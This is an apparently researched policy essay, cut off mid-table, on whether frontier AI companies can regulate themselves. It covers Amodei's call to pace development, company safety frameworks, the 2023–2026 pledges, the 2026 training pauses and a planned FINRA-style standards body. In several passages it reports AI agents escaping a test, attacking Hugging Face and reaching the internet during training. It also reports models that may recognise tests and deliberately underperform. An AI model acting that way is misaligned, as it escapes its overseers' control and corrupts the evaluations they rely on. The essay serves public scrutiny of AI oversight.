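A helmet rule protects the players who vote for it, but a dangerous AI model would mostly hurt people outside the industry. Suppose the companies have a third option, exhaustive testing, which would leave each of them with 2.5 instead of 3 but spare people outside the industry harm worth 4. Even if A and B trusted each other completely, they would settle on ordinary thorough testing, because exhaustive testing would leave them with 1 less between them. Yet with exhaustive testing, the total benefit to the companies and the public would be 3 higher.

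Schelling noted in a footnote that the people who escape such a dilemma may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or firms organising a monopoly, so others may prefer that they had not escaped.

### The call to pace the frontier

Executives have begun to describe their own position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom" and called on developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. AI's growing role in building its own successors had convinced him, as had the July attack on Hugging Face, which showed what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do together. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet, though Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he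 doesn't explain how he reached that forecast. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. A company loses fairly little by admitting evaluators while its rivals refuse, but it could lose a lot by slowing down alone. Anthropic had already made this argument against pausing alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports the company's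 view, quoted in the newsletter The Deep View, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

Amodei's preferred remedy is like the league's helmet rule. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he says he thinks regulating every US frontier developer would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would also reach those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. Since laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Some of that coordination would need government support, because an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

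Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. The next day he wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework, but that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He hoped that other companies would learn from OpenAI's approaches and propose their own, and that the industry would reach shared standards. In effect, he is betting that companies in a repeated game will keep to those standards without a referee, which depends on their being able to check on one another.

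Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk replied "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from public release. Musk's version would be easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has released a model. The speed of research is much harder to observe. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. The article compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, because other countries could not detect those from a distance. An agreement that covers only releases would have a similar gap. For example, the agents that attacked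 Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI had not released.

China makes the problem harder, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, partly through chip controls. The New Indian Express contrasts this with a model of the AI race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. That country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not stop it. Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing, by the newspaper's count.

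Other reactions to the essay concerned Amodei's motives. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Hockey players are a partial answer, since they wanted a rule that none of them was willing to follow alone. The economist George Stigler had a less flattering explanation, that an industry generally acquires regulation for its own benefit. Il Foglio agrees with Stigler, arguing that a limit a company puts on itself becomes an advantage only once the state extends it to competitors. That is true, but it is equally true of a player who wears a helmet and wants the others to wear one, so the argument doesn't show whether a request for regulation is sincere or self-serving.

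A better test is who would bear the cost. A rule that moves both companies in the example from 2 to 3 gives neither an advantage over the other. Costly compliance rules favour big companies, as critics of certification warn, and The American Conservative expects Amodei's proposals to hurt newcomers in this way. His proposals target frontier developers, so most start-ups would avoid the cost at first, but any that reached the frontier would have to pay it while competing with Anthropic.

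Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In his newsletter, Karpf grants that Amodei's worry is reasonable but observes that it was not strong enough to make him delay the share sale.

Both companies have nevertheless delayed training on their own. OpenAI paused training of its latest model for a little more than two weeks in the summer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post from the end of November in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The simple game predicts neither delay. Short delays may do a company little harm, and OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to answer for, but the two cases suggest that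 cutting corners is not always worth the extra 1 in the table.

### How far customers, lawsuits and reputation go

Anyone who thinks companies can regulate themselves should dispute the extra 1 that a company gains by skipping testing. Customers, courts and potential employees may reward a careful company, and if that reward is worth more than 1, testing is the better choice even without a referee.

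Amodei founded Anthropic partly on what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed, and others start to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

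In some of the situations in Schelling's paper, an agreement holds without enforcement. Nobody wants to switch to daylight saving time alone, for example, but once enough people have switched, everyone wants to join them. If business customers came to expect outside testing, a developer without it would lose sales, and the dilemma would disappear. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is a small sign of this kind of pressure, though a promise is easy to make before the evaluators arrive.

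Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice. If an AI agent deletes a firm's files, the firm will complain or change supplier, so developers have good reason to prevent that. The same firm has no way of knowing that a developer shortened its tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and it would probably never suffer the consequences itself.

People harmed by a product they never bought can still sue, but a company can't pay more than it has. Take a company worth 100 whose model has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 1,000. The expected damage is 10, but the company can lose at most 100, so its own expected loss is at most 1. Fear of lawsuits would lead it to spend no more than 1 on preventing harm worth 10. Victims would also have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which may be hard if the evidence is inside the company.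 Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough alone.

A company can earn a good reputation by appearing safe as well as by being safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. His larger complaint is that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead the race to the top, which draws its competitors into both races. He thinks that even the standard Anthropic sets is "woefully inadequate".

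AI companies also partly share a reputation. After a serious accident the public may blame all of them, so a careful company can lose customers because of a careless one. That gives careful companies a reason to want a rule that binds the others. It may also help explain why Amodei, whose company has staked so much on its reputation for safety, writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

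## Company safety commitments and how well they have been kept

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks, and some laws now require companies to publish them, but the companies still write the contents and can change them.

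### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Under a safety framework, a company defines a dangerous capability, tests for it, judges the results, applies safeguards and publishes an account. The company can also amend this procedure. Anthropic's rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI set out its rules in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and explained how it was applying them in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how it was applied to the company's most powerful model.

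| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | Four thresholds | Two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields | "Critical capability levels", in weapons and cybersecurity among other fields |
| Test | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff, with a review before each new stage of use | Its own staff, plus outside testers |
| Rule on the result | Chief executive and a designated officer | Management, with an internal advisory group and a board committee | Internal company councils |
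| Apply safeguards | Filters, vetted access, security against theft | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Filters, monitoring, restricted access |
| Publish | A risk report every three to six months | Reports on individual models | Reports on individual models |
| Amend | Board approves, after consulting a trust | The company | The company |

Anthropic's four thresholds are these:

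- A model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science education to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- Models could automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically.

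Only the threshold for AI research includes a number. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This is a much higher bar than doubling productivity, and Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition in April after readers confused the two.

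None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, but OpenAI tracks that risk, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. The two companies would therefore classify the same model differently, and it might trigger one company's procedure but not the other's.

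A badly designed test can make a dangerous model appear harmless. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, for example by letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out this technique and others equally basic. A newer problem is that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Google's Argon report has a section on this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it as a limitation of the company's own assessment. Anthropic's report also contains a review of that assessment by Claude, the model family being assessed.

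Where testers work within a company also matters. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported that 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's models would move in September from DeepMind to the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move separates them from the engineers who want to launch the models, which could make them more independent. But their new colleagues' job is to make Google look good to governments, so the specialists may face pressure from them instead.

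At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the model goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the company's argument relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. The trust may be weaker than this suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus for the company's share sale that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

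Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, before customers can use it. After its agents escaped from a test in July, OpenAI began training frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's post, adds that a central control room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

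Anthropic redacts some passages in its published risk reports, though at least 200 employees see the full text. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for AI research and the redactions remove information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's own leaders and trustees decide whether both conditions hold, although the trust can also request a review at any time.

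AI companies can change their safety rules more easily than they can follow them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026 and four revisions by 8 July.

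### The pledges of 2023, 2024 and 2026

Companies have also made joint promises, usually with a government as host. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments were not legally binding. The companies promised to have their models tested before release, to protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do. Longterm Wiki's list of the commitments also includes technical means of identifying AI-generated content and research on risks such as bias, loss of privacy and weapons of mass destruction.

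The pledge that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 was narrower and stricter. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or release the model. Four more companies signed later. This was as close as the industry has come to a joint promise to stop if the risks became too high, although each company set its own limit.

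The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is vaguer than either and has fewer signatories, with six companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

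The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the Cato Institute praised in October is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times gives the full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also uses the second half for what the companies signed.

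Its four steps form a series of checks inside each company. During training and after release, the internal controls have to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that break into computer systems. The internal team has to make sure staff fix any problems, and the board committee receives everyone's reports, including the outside auditor's.

The chain could catch many problems if companies built it properly, but the wording leaves them plenty of room to do less. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, where agreements must be verifiable and enforceable by law. The author points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" take the four steps. Any government lawyer would strike out those two words,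 the author argues, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken the promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly and develop standards.

Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Companies also do not have to publish their audit results, PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. As of 4 December, however, the accord remained voluntary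 and Congress had no clear consensus on what a law should contain, the Associated Press reported in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) used a detailed rubric to grade all sixteen companies on the eight 2023 commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

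A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and companies have sensible reasons to keep security details from potential thieves. A company can also gain marks by publishing a thorough document that its staff ignore. The scores are therefore good evidence of which companies let outsiders check their promises, but weaker evidence of which companies kept them.

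Twelve companies, Anthropic and the eleven others in GovAI's count, had a safety framework by about the time Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Twenty had signed the Seoul pledge, so at most three in five had done the easiest part of it, having a framework, a year after the deadline. The count includes a framework with exact thresholds and one with none, and it doesn't measure whether companies followed their frameworks.

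For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their safety frameworks, their handling of current harms and their plans for controlling much more powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on preparation for the most extreme risks.

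Expert grades can take account of quality, which a count can't, but another panel might weigh the same facts differently. The institute also campaigns, which is no reason to dismiss its grades but does show that it has a view. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written Swedish news item from Techkoll, reports that the institute condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself.

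The two companies whose models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 had the best grades on the index. Their models may simply have been the most capable, and a worse-run company might have missed such a break-in or kept it quiet. Still, a high grade for safety practices evidently did not mean that the practices would hold.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the clearest promise any developer had made. If tests showed that a model had crossed a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would stop developing and deploying it, whatever its competitors did.

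Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its policy now has two columns, one listing the steps the company expects to take by itself and the other listing what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the second column on its own. Its main reason is that pausing alone would let careless developers set the pace, and it adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company also blamed policymakers for turning towards competitiveness and growth, and complained that safety discussions had made little headway at federal level.

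Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. City AM's summary, that the company will not halt a dangerous model if a rival has released a similar one, goes slightly too far. Anthropic is no longer bound to pause in that case, but it remains free to and says it would strongly consider doing so.

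OpenAI had adopted a similar exception ten months earlier. Its April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

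Conditional promises like these work only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, but each company judges the others from outside. The promises also let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. If OpenAI may relax because a third company has done so, and Anthropic may carry on because OpenAI has caught up, one reckless release could loosen both frameworks without either company breaking a rule.

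GovAI on balance defends Anthropic's change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the outcome depends on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz also thanks the company for its honesty. But he writes that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder to trust Anthropic or to strike deals between companies and governments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he calls flexibility the new document's basic design principle.

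Both sides are partly right about Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause. Keeping a promise that the company already expected to break would have misled governments, which might have put off a law because they thought Anthropic would stop by itself. But Anthropic also writes that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice, so nobody will know whether it would have done so. The rewritten policy also fits poorly with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for what competitors do.

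Anthropic had already made smaller changes to its safety commitments. In 2023 it said it would define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level three without having defined level four in the detail it had promised. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published by the newsletter Obsolete, quoted a company spokesperson as saying that the 2023 version was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The main list of versions did not mention that the promise had been removed, and readers could find this out only by opening a marked-up PDF. About a week before the launch, the company also amended a footnote so that the security standard for level three no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning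 skilled people who already work there.

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has measured itself against a public list of goals, which it describes as targets to be graded on openly rather than hard commitments. The goals vary widely in difficulty. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), by April it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research by choosing two projects and starting work on them, and it had met another by writing an internal report on data retention. A third goal was to build an internal method of defeating its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its bounty programmes between April and September. This goal was demanding and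 measurable, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop work in 2026, even though it sometimes hurt them. The best example in favor of the frameworks is OpenAI's decision in August to restrict work on Astra, an unreleased model. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, so it stopped all work on the model that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on a test result before it was sure, as a safety framework should require. Astra had no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but the attack had happened only a few weeks earlier, which made it easier for OpenAI to act.

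Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training that prepares models for customers for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, AFP reported. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI can release a model with that rating once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

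On 20 September a research model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public at launch, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

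Holding back a finished model is especially expensive, because the company has already paid to train it and rivals can sell theirs in the meantime. But no outsider ordered the pauses, set the conditions for ending them or, as far as anyone has reported, checked that the work had stopped. The companies also chose how long to wait, and most waits lasted weeks.

Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of restraint has limits. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus commits the company to outside evaluators but not to slowing down alone. In November, while its share sale was still going ahead, the company announced that it had activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report that Techkoll cites.

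### Fast rules and friendly judges

Companies can act much faster than a legislature. OpenAI stopped its training runs while Congress was still discussing draft bills, and it rewrote safeguards within weeks of finding that the old ones had failed.

AI companies also know the technology, including which of their own rules don't work. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety margin so that its tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, the company admitted that testing methods weren't good enough to establish such a margin with confidence, and it changed the policy. If a law had set the margin, developers would have had to fake compliance or wait for lawmakers to fix it. Anthropic itself reported the lapse, along with a round of tests that had finished three days late. Companies would be less likely to report small breaches if they expected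 a fine for each one.

The same episode gives critics their strongest evidence. Anthropic listed four cases in which it had fallen short of its 2023 policy, and in three of them its remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. After running tests late, for instance, it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Each change was reasonable by itself, but over time a company that can change either its conduct or its rules will often find it easier to change the rules.

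OpenAI's framework had a similar problem in August 2026. The company announced a rewrite just as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The new rules may well be stricter, since OpenAI was tightening its controls at the time. But outsiders cannot stop a company from loosening its rules just when they begin to constrain it.

People who judge their own company's risks also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's chief executive signs off its risk assessments and also runs its share sale. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) that big technology companies decided whether their own models were safe and "nobody else has a veto". In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues that the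 White House accord leaves developers free to define how much oversight they get.

Expertise also counts for less as models improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. Developers still understand their models best, but less well than they used to, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

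Expertise and speed are good reasons to let companies draft technical rules, run tests and stop their own models in an emergency. They are much weaker reasons to let company executives decide that a worrying test result is acceptable or that a rule no longer applies. Anthropic takes a similar view in its own policy, saying that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which frontier developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this by voluntary agreement in the meantime.

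## Industry standards bodies and the planned Standards Authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry safety organisation, in July 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that the founders invited other developers to join. Amazon and Meta did so in 2024, and by July 2026 Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site.

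The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit with a mandate to identify best practices and support the development of standards, advance research, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It has published a technical report on how developers test for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement is valuable because a trick that gets one company's model to help with a weapon may well work on another's, and a company loses little by warning its rivals.

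None of the three mandates involves enforcement. The Forum has no inspectors, cannot fine anyone, and does not require members to follow its best practices.

### Hassabis's proposal

Without an agreed system, AI companies might face restrictions like those the US government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placed two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI limited its next model to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

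That month, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, with a board of independent directors and company representatives. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the organisation in confidence. Auditors would examine the models themselves only once agreed standards existed.

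Hassabis went further on 14 July. He wanted the new body to test models itself, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. His plan would work as follows:

1. The body sets the benchmarks for frontier status, which apply whatever a model's country of origin and whether or not its developer publishes the weights.
2. The developer shares the model for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary at first.
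3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but Hassabis wants the body to build up its own secret tests, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

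Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. News coverage often mentions that independent members would hold a majority on the board. This detail comes from Axios' account of its interview with Hassabis, and his essay does not include it. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

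People who seldom agree about regulation supported the plan. David Sacks, previously the Trump administration's lead on AI and generally an opponent of licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). Critics concentrated on the fifth step. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research non-profit, told the same publication that the plan needed "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis gives no date for the change and does not say who would decide that the tests had been shown to work. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who criticised the White House accord, made a similar point in TechCentral. He said international banking standards worked because countries that ignored them suffered for it, whereas voluntary compliance produces only "a suggestion".

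The plan also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Closing the US market would do much less harm to a company that gives its model away than to one that sells there. The plan wouldn't prevent a repeat of June either, because the government would keep its export-control powers whatever the body decided.

### From a federal partnership to SAFA

In July the White House was considering something close to Hassabis's plan. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body under the SEC. By late September the companies were planning to go ahead without the government. The Information first reported this, and 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives a detailed account in Chinese.

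The federal plan stalled after officials drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had publicly questioned new AI regulation, and the order did not win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Congress was making little progress ahead of the November elections.

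According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what the companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying auditors.

The third task could be the most useful because companies have worded their joint pledges so loosely. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

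The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) notes that he was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz before he advised the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. While in government he told the Financial Times that there would be no "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Others under discussion included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific advisers, Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on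 the list, and some may have dropped out of consideration.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources cited by The Information, including the body's name, timetable and tasks, the candidates, and the explanation for the stalled federal plan. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report. OpenAI has confirmed on the record only that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, as eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported in mid-September.

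The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026, and the September reports remain the fullest account of the plan. Later events could change the plan. Six companies, including SAFA's three founders, signed the White House accord five days after the story appeared and agreed to develop standards together. In November Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress passed it, the government would take over part of the work planned for SAFA. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, became chair of Google DeepMind, and has said he will spend more time on policy, The National reports.

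### How FINRA works

The companies based SAFA on FINRA, but much of FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees pay for most of FINRA's work.

FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it, although routine changes can take effect sooner. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that members of the public outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but that public members can drift towards the industry's view as their own interests change.

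FINRA examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Firms must hand over the records they ask for, and refusal is itself an offence. If FINRA brings a case, a hearing panel can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the Utah firm Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to shut a model out of the US market could face the same legal objection unless a government agency reviewed its decisions.

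Critics say that FINRA is too soft on its members despite these powers. In 2021 it imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood, but that was only about 3% of the company's roughly $1.8 billion in revenue that year. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has complained that some large brokers find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". A consulting firm that advises lawyers in investor disputes found at least 13 firms that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year.

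| | FINRA | SAFA, according to the September reports |
|---|---|---|
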